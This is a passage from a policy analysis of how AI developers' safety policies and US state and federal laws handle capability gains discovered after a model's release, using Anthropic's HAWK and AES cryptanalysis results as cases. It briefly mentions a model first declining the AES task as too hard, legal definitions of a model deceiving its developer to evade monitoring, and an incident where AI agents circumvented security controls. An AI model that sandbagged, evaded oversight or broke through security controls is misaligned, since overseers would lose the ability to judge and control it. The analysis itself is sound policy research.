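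Government testers can work with classified data that a developer's staff may never see. They can also spend more on testing. AISI's findings on token budgets, for example, came from a government's own work. OpenAI lists regulators among the people who might alert it to a safety incident. When a developer learns of a new capability from a government, reporting it back to that government adds little, although other governments may still not know about it.

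Users discover capabilities while trying to get work done. OpenAI's list of channels also includes user feedback, its own employees and the press. People who get a model to do something remarkable often announce it, but they are less likely to do so if they committed a crime.

### The attack on HAWK

The best-documented recent achievement of this kind came from inside a developer, where AI helped uncover a weakness in HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. Leiden researchers were on the international team that designed it. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

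On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had found a much faster attack. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Several copies of the model worked together in a scaffold similar to Claude Code, with access to mathematical software and published papers. The researcher mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at customer prices.

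For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to break. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so the attack put no one at immediate risk.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and infrastructure providers on 7 April (Miller, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). It gave HAWK's designers the attack in June, at most 12 weeks later, and published it 16 weeks after the release. On 29 July, a cryptographer nevertheless called Mythos "(still) unreleased" in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), since the public could not buy it. A rule that applies to released models would have to specify whether such limited access counts as release.

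The model most likely already had this ability and used it here for the first time. Anthropic mentions no retraining and attributes the attack to the same Mythos Preview that customers had been using, with a suitable scaffold and a large budget. The evidence is incomplete, because AISI tested more than one checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so the name does not guarantee identical weights. Anthropic also does not describe an earlier failed attempt on HAWK, and a single success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed at similar work. Rerunning the project on the April weights would resolve most of these uncertainties.

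A second result in the same publication is a clearer example of the elicitation gap. Another Anthropic researcher asked the model to improve on the best attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first the model would not engage with the problem and wrote that the cipher was too hard to attack. A tester who stopped after these first runs would have recorded no ability. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. After a few more short messages of encouragement and several days of work, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

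The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it from start to finish. A developer can therefore have a result for weeks before knowing whether it is correct, which complicates any reporting deadline.

A user outside Anthropic with the same access and $100,000 could have attempted the same project, and might have told Anthropic nothing.

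### What developers have promised to retest

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks. Anthropic's was the first. Under the 2023 version, if Anthropic learned that its testing had missed some of a released model's capabilities, and that the model could pass the tests for a higher danger level, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

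The October 2024 version called for a full reassessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. The second trigger mattered for released models because it counted improvements that people had made without a new training run.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and contains neither the 2023 clause nor the 2024 triggers. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model, with test results, other evidence of each model's capabilities, and the protections in place. Between reports, it promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater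 risks of certain kinds. It does not promise a separate analysis when a released model turns out to be more capable than previously thought.

Anthropic would not report that gain until its next Risk Report. Each report only has to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a discovery made just after that cut-off could go unreported for about seven months. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. A released model that became much better at hacking would therefore not cross any of them, though Anthropic can include other threats in a Risk Report.

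GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February rewrite, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defence of dropping the sixfold buffer, which Anthropic could not verify. It is a less convincing defence of dropping the 2023 clause, because that clause only required Anthropic to act on a discovery, not to predict one.

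Google decides whether to retest a model mainly when its weights change. It fully assesses a new model before the first external release. After a later round of post-training, it checks whether the new version has gained enough capability to need another full assessment. A better scaffold for the old version would not prompt this check, because it involves no post-training. Google says that it may test more often if its safety buffer looks too small for the pace of progress, and that it learns from monitoring after release.

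OpenAI's wording comes closest to covering a capability gain in an unchanged model. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has "reason to believe a model's risk profile may have materially changed". A newly published scaffold could give it such a reason, but OpenAI does not commit to running the tests. It does commit to deciding every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Users of the older model could still exploit the gain during that month and afterward.

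| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google (April 2026) | OpenAI (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time elapsed | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months on all publicly deployed models | No published interval for retesting a released model | Decision every 6 months on updating reports for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Compute added | No figure; the fourfold trigger has gone | No figure; a check after each round of post-training | No figure; further post-training can prompt an updated report |
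| New elicitation method | No separate trigger | No separate trigger; may test more often if progress erodes the safety buffer | No separate trigger; may retest if it has reason to think the risk has changed |
| Promise to tell a government about a gain | None | Aims to, if the risk is material and unmitigated | Only where the law requires a report |

OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this policy because its models were approaching or reaching the policy's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

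### Whether they promise to tell a government

Anthropic's policy does not commit it to notifying a government when a released model gains a dangerous capability. Officials can read the public Risk Reports, but Anthropic may remove sensitive details from them. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to share with policymakers the most worrying routes to a weapon and advice on detecting them. That would help a government prepare, but the government would not learn from it that a particular model has changed. Anthropic has sometimes gone further than its policy requires, as when it gave US officials advance copies of the HAWK and AES results.

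Google comes closest to promising to notify authorities. If it judges that a model has reached one of its critical capability levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where doing so would make frontier AI safer. This may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. The statement sets no deadline, and Google need not tell anyone about a dangerous gain if it believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk.

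OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to report incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, and otherwise to consider whether contacting anyone is advisable. OpenAI has shown that it can disclose a finding quickly. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* and said it would work with government agencies to test the model.

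OpenAI made its first announcement before it was certain that Astra met the threshold, which gave outsiders 25 days' more warning than if it had waited. It concluded that the model met the threshold on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. This means that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. But OpenAI was already testing Astra intensively ahead of its release, and a model that had been on sale for a year would probably get less attention.

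## Why quarterly reports arrive late or not at all

Under Anthropic's policy, a newly discovered capability gain in a released model can wait for the next scheduled Risk Report. A reporting system that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have worked similarly, with reports going to the government. It never took effect, but it shows in detail what happens when a discovery has to wait for a filing date. It also prompted two early proposals for a capability notification.

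### The 2024 Commerce proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, sent selected companies a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024. On 11 September it proposed in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, to make the reporting regular.

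The proposal covered US citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the country, but only if they were carrying out an "applicable activity" or planned to within six months. The applicable activities were training runs of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed could finish a 10^26-operation run in under twelve days. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies qualified, and possibly none. All or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

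Companies would notify BIS of their activities by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to supply anything missing from its reply and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company whose activities had ended would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

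Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office, in *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). A further order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

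BIS never finished the rule, which would have become section 702.7 of the federal regulations on industry surveys. In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR Part 702* still ended at section 702.6. FR Tracker's record of the rulemaking, *Docket No. 240905-0231*, contains only the proposal, so BIS seems to have abandoned it without formally withdrawing it. The proposal had cited as its main authority Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the statute.

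### How long a discovery would wait

Suppose the rule had taken effect and had required the developer in the invented example to report the jump from 10% to 60% that it discovered on 1 July. The 15 July filing would cover the quarter that ended in June, so the developer could wait until 15 October, 106 days after the discovery. A gain found on 30 September would be due on the same date, 15 days later. If discoveries are equally likely on any day, the average wait is about 60 days, which is half a quarter plus the two weeks between the quarter's end and the filing date.

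The email of 15 October would also contain very little information. BIS would learn the model's score and how the scaffold worked only from the answers to its questions, and the proposal set no deadline for BIS to send those questions. If BIS sent them the same day, the answers would be due on 14 November, 136 days after the discovery. One round of clarification, again with no delay at BIS, would take until 21 November, day 143. If somebody had published the scaffold on 1 July, attackers could have used it throughout that time.

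A quarterly schedule suits large training runs much better than discoveries of new capabilities, since a company has to plan a run and find the chips for it. Because the notices covered plans for the next six months, BIS could have heard about many runs before they began, but nobody could have given it that much notice of a discovery.

Developers can also game fixed reporting dates to some extent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, warned in its comment that a developer could start a risky training run right after filing a report, and it wanted extra reports partly for this reason (MIRI, 2024). A developer could also schedule its most awkward tests for just after a filing.

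### Whether the gain would count at all

The proposed duty to notify depended on computing power, although BIS described the proposal as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". The rule defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and expressly included fine-tuning, but only a run of more than 10^26 operations had to be reported. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10^19, a ten-millionth of that. A new scaffold, a better prompt or a larger token budget usually involves no training.

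In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF pointed out that another part of Commerce had already recommended judging risk by a model's capabilities instead of its computing power. The Commerce proposal used capabilities in one place, its definition of a dual-use foundation model. That definition included models that someone could "easily" modify to be dangerous, but meeting it did not oblige anyone to send a notice.

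BIS could also have learned of the jump to 60% through its follow-up questions. It had to ask about "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance in relevant AI red-team testing" (red-teaming is a structured search for a system's flaws and for ways to misuse it), which would include models already on sale. BIS also had to ask for other information on safety, reliability and risks to national security. A leading developer nearly always has a large training run or a new cluster in preparation, so it would have received these questions regularly. If its own testers had found the jump, truthful answers should have included it, about 136 days late.

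But the questions would probably have missed the gain in several situations. BIS would send them only after a company had notified it of an applicable activity. A company that had trained one very large model and then stopped could state each quarter that it had no applicable activities, even if its staff had just learned that the model could attack networks. The text of the rule required only that statement, though BIS's explanatory notes mention reporting "additions, updates, or changes" to earlier information, which might cover a new test result.

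People also discover capabilities outside red-teaming. Anthropic's researcher found the attack on HAWK while doing cryptography with the model, and a company could reasonably have left that out of an answer about red-team results. The catch-all question might have covered it, depending on BIS's wording. An academic or customer who built the scaffold would not have had to report anything, since building one is not an applicable activity.

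METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) found another gap in the question on red-teaming. BIS's notes listed the tests it cared about, including those for help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. The rule itself omitted the list, and METR asked BIS to restore it. METR also noted that the rule referred to measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests", although better performance on a test of help with biological weapons would mean a more dangerous model.

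### Requests for a faster route

Several groups that supported the proposal wanted BIS to hear about important developments between filing dates. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, gave the example closest to a post-release gain. Its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* cited reports that one large developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model before launch, and that the team judged the model unsafe on further review after its release. (Employees gave differing accounts of the reason.) Encode Justice calculated that BIS might not have heard about this for two and a half months. The proposed dates allowed a wait of up to about three and a half months.

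Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information outside the quarterly schedule, and suggested the two weeks before or after a large training run and the two weeks before a public release. This would not necessarily have helped, because neither window covers a review that takes place after launch. BIS would also have to know that there was something to ask about.

IAPS, an AI policy institute, similarly worried in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly reports could miss rapid breakthroughs, and asked that BIS be able to request extra ones. MIRI went further and wanted companies to report significant, unanticipated developments on their own initiative. It observed that post-training enhancements can bring large improvements faster than training runs do, and that better elicitation could make existing models concerning. But its example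 of the duty, with a deadline of perhaps one business week, was a company that unexpectedly decides to train a very large model, so it is somewhat unclear whether a better scaffold would have counted.

Two comments asked for a capability notification without calling it that. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, recommended that companies have five days to report "major capability improvements that have imminent implications for national defense". It reasoned that some advances may be sudden and that BIS may need to know about them before the next quarter.

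The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wanted companies to report "unforeseen system behaviors" within one week of discovery. Its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), defined these as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably expect from a company's planned activities. Chaudhry argued that capabilities advance unevenly and unpredictably, that important developments can take only days, and that an extreme one might need BIS's immediate attention. The company would also include the discovery in its next quarterly report, so the urgent notice would not have to be complete.

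Palisade's trigger depends on how serious a gain is. It would cover a dangerous improvement that the company had expected, but "major" and "imminent" leave the company plenty of room to decide that a result on a simulated network doesn't qualify. The Future of Life Institute's trigger depends on whether the gain was foreseen. It would cover the jump to 60% if nobody saw it coming, but a developer that had correctly forecast the effect of a larger token budget could say that the resulting capability was not unforeseen. A developer that forecasts well would then have less to report than one that forecasts badly, which seems backwards.

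Unlike the rule they were commenting on, the two proposals did not make the duty depend on a new training run. But both bound only the companies that the rule already covered. If an outsider found a capability gain, BIS would hear about it only if the outsider told one of those companies or chose to contact BIS. Palisade and the Future of Life Institute asked for a protected channel for companies' employees to contact BIS directly. Chaudhry noted that staff researchers are often the first to come across a worrying capability and may disagree with what their employer reports.

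### The case for fewer reports

Industry groups wanted BIS to ask for reports less often. The Computer & Communications Industry Association proposed reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions instead of 30 (CCIA, 2024). The Software & Information Industry Association also wanted one or two reports a year, and warned that BIS might collect so much data that it became less useful (SIIA, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted a single annual report. Anthropic asked for half-yearly reports and more time to answer, according to Bullock, who found no leading developer opposed to mandatory reporting as such.

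The three associations mainly objected to the work involved. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and all three considered this too low. The Chamber said a report would need contributions from the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, test them and forecast customers' demand, and from the lawyers who advise them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) replied, in effect, that these costs are minimal compared with the cost of developing a large model. That is surely right about the money, but it doesn't answer the complaint that reports take up the time of the few people who understand the tests.

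Less frequent reports would have made the delay much longer. The table applies BIS's proposed deadline, the fifteenth of the month after the period ends, to each report and excludes the time for questions and answers.

| Schedule | Longest wait | Average wait | Support in the 2024 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 45 days | 30 days | None; shown for comparison |
| Quarterly | 106 days | 60 days | Center for AI Policy; MIRI, with extra reports |
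| Half-yearly | 198 days | 106 days | Anthropic; CCIA and SIIA as one option |
| Yearly | 379 days | 197 days | U.S. Chamber of Commerce; CCIA and SIIA as the other option |

Filing more often is a lot of extra work to learn about rare events. Monthly reports would require three times the paperwork of quarterly ones and still leave an average wait of a month.

The industry groups objected to a long quarterly questionnaire. They filed on the same day as the Future of Life Institute, so they were not responding to its idea of a short notice about a single discovery. A government could accept their argument, move the full report to twice a year, and still require the short notice. The notice would also create work, because somebody would have to decide quickly whether a test result was serious enough to send. SIIA's warning about too much data would also apply if companies reported every small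 improvement as a precaution.

### California's quarterly summaries

Of the rules now in force, SB 53's reporting requirement is the closest to the Commerce proposal. It requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, meaning use by the company's own staff, for instance to write code or do research. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, lawmakers recognised that a model can create risks even if only employees have access to it. One such risk is that the model gets around the company's oversight.

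An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal risk assessments. Lawmakers replaced that requirement with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the Office to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and exempts the summaries from public records requests. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, but that report does not have to cover the summaries. The law also allows the Office to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but has no equivalent provision for the summaries. A federal agency that could act on a new hacking capability might therefore never learn what California knew about it.

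SB 53's schedule is looser than BIS's. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the law as letting a developer replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule", and the law sets no maximum. A developer could propose six months and argue that this is reasonable because Anthropic once chose the same interval for its own tests to do them more thoroughly.

California's trigger fits the problem better than BIS's did, because it doesn't depend on training runs. If employees build a scaffold that makes an old model much more dangerous, and the company's assessment covers this, the next summary should mention it. Companies often test new tools internally first, so the Office may learn of some gains before customers have them.

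A developer could leave a gain that appears in public use out of its summary and still comply with the provision. If a customer builds the scaffold in the invented example and the developer notices it through monitoring, the danger comes from what customers might do, but the law asks for summaries of the danger from internal use. A cautious company would probably include the gain anyway, because its employees use the same model and could run the same scaffold. The provision also covers only assessments, so a developer that has noticed a gain but not yet assessed it has nothing to summarise. SB 53's separate duty to report incidents would not apply either, since nothing in the example has gone wrong.

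*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Regular summaries can serve that purpose even when they arrive too late to help in an emergency. But the summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any has mentioned a capability gain.

### What periodic reports do well

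The case for periodic reports is good, but it rests mostly on argument because BIS's system never ran and California's summaries are secret. A company that must file on a fixed date doesn't first have to decide that something is alarming. Under the Commerce proposal, a company with nothing to report would have had to say so in writing for seven quarters in a row, which is harder to do carelessly than staying silent. Fixed dates also let companies plan the work, which was one of BIS's reasons for choosing them.

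Officials also learn from reading regular reports. Bullock argued that BIS would need experience to work out what information to collect and what it meant, and would gain that experience by handling reports continually. An agency that hears from developers only in emergencies would have to learn to interpret capability tests during one.

Some capability gains come gradually, from cheaper computing or a series of small improvements in scaffolds, so there is no single day on which to report them. A notification duty triggered by a sudden jump could miss them, but a quarterly report that repeated the same tests with the best tools and budgets then available would show the scores rising.

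Periodic reports would also make urgent ones easier to understand. If a developer told an agency in July that its model now completed a simulated attack in 60% of attempts, officials would want to know the previous figure, how large a token budget the earlier testers had used, and which safeguards the developer had chosen based on their result. If a January report had already given these details, the July notice could be a few lines long.

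## Laws triggered by releases and incidents

Quarterly reports are due on a schedule, but most other reporting duties in American AI law begin with an event. A release trigger requires a developer to publish information when it offers a new or changed model. An incident trigger requires it to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. In the invented example of the jump from 10% to 60% on 1 July, the developer released nothing that day and nothing went wrong, so the three state laws that use these triggers would require neither kind of report.

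### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of its provisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

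In December 2026, only California's law is in force. To compare all three laws, suppose the model is released in January 2027 and its capability jumps on 1 July.

The laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template to which Illinois added mandatory audits. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the differences between those two states' laws "minor but meaningful" but consider the convergence more important.

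All three laws apply to "frontier developers", those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have started to. They impose more duties on large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The example assumes a large frontier developer. A customer who builds a scaffold around the model, or fine-tunes it with little computing power, has not itself used that many operations. On a plain reading, that customer is not a frontier developer and has no duty to report.

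### When a release report is due

California's law requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words.

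Deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Limited access such as Anthropic gave to Mythos Preview therefore counts as deployment, unless its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. When somebody combines the model with other software on 1 July, no deployment takes place, because the developer already made it available for that use in January.

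None of the three laws defines "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to require a new report. One developer could count any change that greatly raises scores on dangerous tasks, while another could count only changes to the weights. Each law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so this choice has legal consequences. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

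Even a developer with generous criteria would probably not have to report the example's jump in capability, because it has not deployed a modified model. It might have to file a report later if it responded to the jump by retraining the model to refuse network attacks and then released the retrained version.

The January report would remain online with its outdated 10%. The laws forbid "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", but they make an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, as the January figure was. They contain no express duty to correct the figure later, so they probably let a developer keep quiet about a gain, although they may stop it from denying one. A developer that repeated the 10% in August as its current estimate, knowing about the 60%, would have a much weaker claim to this exception.

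### When an incident report is due

All three states define a "critical safety incident" as any one of four things:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

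The jump to 60% is none of these, because nobody stole the weights, came to harm or lost control of the model. The model attacked a simulated network because a tester told it to.

Deception is the only item on the list that requires no injury or damage. Lawmakers were evidently willing to require a report before anyone gets hurt, but only for something a model does, not for a newly discovered capability. A model that openly completes a network attack when asked is therefore not reportable, although one that hides its work from its developer may be.

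The duty might not arise even if criminals used the scaffold. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If criminals used the scaffold to break into a group of hospitals and caused $40 million of damage without injuring anyone, then on the most natural reading no catastrophic risk would have materialized, and the developer would not have to report the attack.

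The definition also counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which a person watches the model and redirects it when it gets stuck may therefore fall outside the definition, even though such help may make the model more effective. The definition has no such condition for biological and chemical weapons, and covers a model that gives a person expert-level help with them.

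The developer would have to file a report if the model, acting unsupervised, attacked a water system on 1 August and seriously injured 60 people. If the developer learned of this on 3 August, California would allow it 15 days, until 18 August, which is 48 days after the jump. New York and Illinois would allow 72 hours from when the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so until 6 August at the latest, 36 days after the jump.

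All three laws also have a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, but it applies only when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Even if the danger were imminent, a scaffold that anyone could download and use tomorrow would not trigger the deadline unless such an incident had already occurred.

These limits seem somewhat at odds with the laws' stated purpose. California's legislature found that timely incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models", and New York's legislature made a similar finding. Yet neither law lists the emergence of a capability as an incident. A court might use the findings to interpret an unclear phrase, but it probably could not use them to add a fifth kind of incident.

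New York could close the gap without a new statute, because its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to make rules. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. A developer might argue that the awkward phrase "may consider" does not include the power to impose a wholly new duty. Even so, the provision is the clearest basis for a capability notification in any of the three laws. California's incident-reporting section authorises regulations for a much narrower purpose, letting developers comply through an equivalent federal rule.

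An employee who knew about the jump could also tell the authorities voluntarily. Illinois protects staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if no incident has occurred, but it gives employees a right to speak without placing any duty on the company.

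### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would create national versions of these duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

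The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but it would count any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even without death or injury. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi describes the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of AI agents circumvented security controls and compromised another organisation's systems. If developers lost control of a frontier model in a similar incident and nobody was hurt, the FRONTIER Act would require a report, but the loss-of-control provisions in the state laws would not.

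The developer would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department once it had facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. But discovering a capability is still not an incident, so neither reporting period would begin on 1 July.

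#### A new definition of substantial modification

The bill defines "substantial modification", a term the states leave developers to define, as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its three examples are allowing users to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature. The developer would have to publish a report that includes the results of any risk assessment made under its safety framework, before or at the time of the change.

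This suits post-release gains better than a test based on the model file. A developer that gives an old model a browser or a better scaffold changes how it deploys the model, even if the weights stay the same. Raising the hourly limit on requests, as a company does in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, might also qualify, though the bill does not mention usage limits.

The definition covers changes to the weights less well. If a developer replaces a model with a further-trained version on the same terms, that is hard to call a change in deployment. The developer might have to treat the version as a new model instead. Such updates can matter, as AISI found with the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

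The definition is also somewhat circular. A change counts only if it "necessitates" a risk assessment, so a developer that sees no need for one could conclude that it owes no report. To limit this discretion, the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write criteria. Those criteria could require a report whenever a new feature raises a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by a certain amount. They could not easily cover a scaffold that someone else builds, because the developer has not changed how it offers the model.

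#### Reports from outside verifiers

One provision of the bill comes close to a capability notification, but it puts the duty to report on a verifier rather than the developer. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verifier to assess how well they manage catastrophic risk, and the verifier would report at least every six months. This would apply to developers that, over the previous 36 months, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

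Between those reports, the verifier would have to send an extra one if it determined that an earlier favourable finding no longer held "in light of new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes". This would apply even if the weights had not changed and nobody had been harmed. The report would have to reach both the Commerce Department and the developer within seven days of that determination. If the verifier learned of the jump to 60% and decided on 10 July that the developer's safeguards were no longer adequate, its report would be due by 17 July.

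This might be the most useful part of the bill for the invented example, but it has weaknesses. The seven days start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, however long that takes. The developer must provide information on request, but the provision doesn't expressly require it to volunteer a discovery that the verifier has no reason to ask about. A large capability gain would also go unreported if the verifier thought the existing safeguards could handle it. A developer below the spending and revenue thresholds would have no verifier.

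#### The override of state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in several areas, including incident reporting and the disclosure of a model's capabilities in connection with risks of catastrophic harm. The bill defines incident reporting broadly for this purpose, to include safety incidents and "other events" in a model's development, training, evaluation or release that bear on its potential to cause such harm.

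A test that shows a large rise in hacking ability is very likely such an event. States could not then require developers to report it, and neither would the bill. The verifiers' reports would fill only part of this gap. Because the ban covers enforcement, it seems aimed at both existing laws such as SB 53 and future ones, though a state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new".

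The ban protects only companies that build or own models. The bill preserves states' power to regulate people who use or deploy AI systems, provided this puts no obligations on developers regarding how they develop, train, evaluate or release models. A state might therefore still be able to require a report from a company that built a dangerous scaffold around somebody else's model, though current state laws don't cover such companies.

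#### Status of the bill

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that on 24 August a member of the House was still pressing for a September markup, a committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills do not carry over to the new Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it has not passed by then.

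### The same scaffold in different hands

The table applies the laws to variations on the example. It covers only release reports, incident reports and the proposed verifiers' reports.

| What happens | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider builds the scaffold and scores 60% in a test | No report | None from the developer; possibly one from its verifier |
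| The developer's staff build the scaffold and keep it internal | No report | None from the developer; possibly one from its verifier |
| The developer sells the scaffold as a new feature | Public report by launch, if the developer's own criteria count this as a substantial modification | Public report by launch, if the change is significant and makes a new risk assessment necessary |
| A thief copies the weights but injures nobody | No report | Report within 72 hours |
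| Criminals use the scaffold and cause $40 million of damage, with no injuries | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The model attacks a water system unsupervised and seriously injures 60 people | Report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Report within 72 hours |

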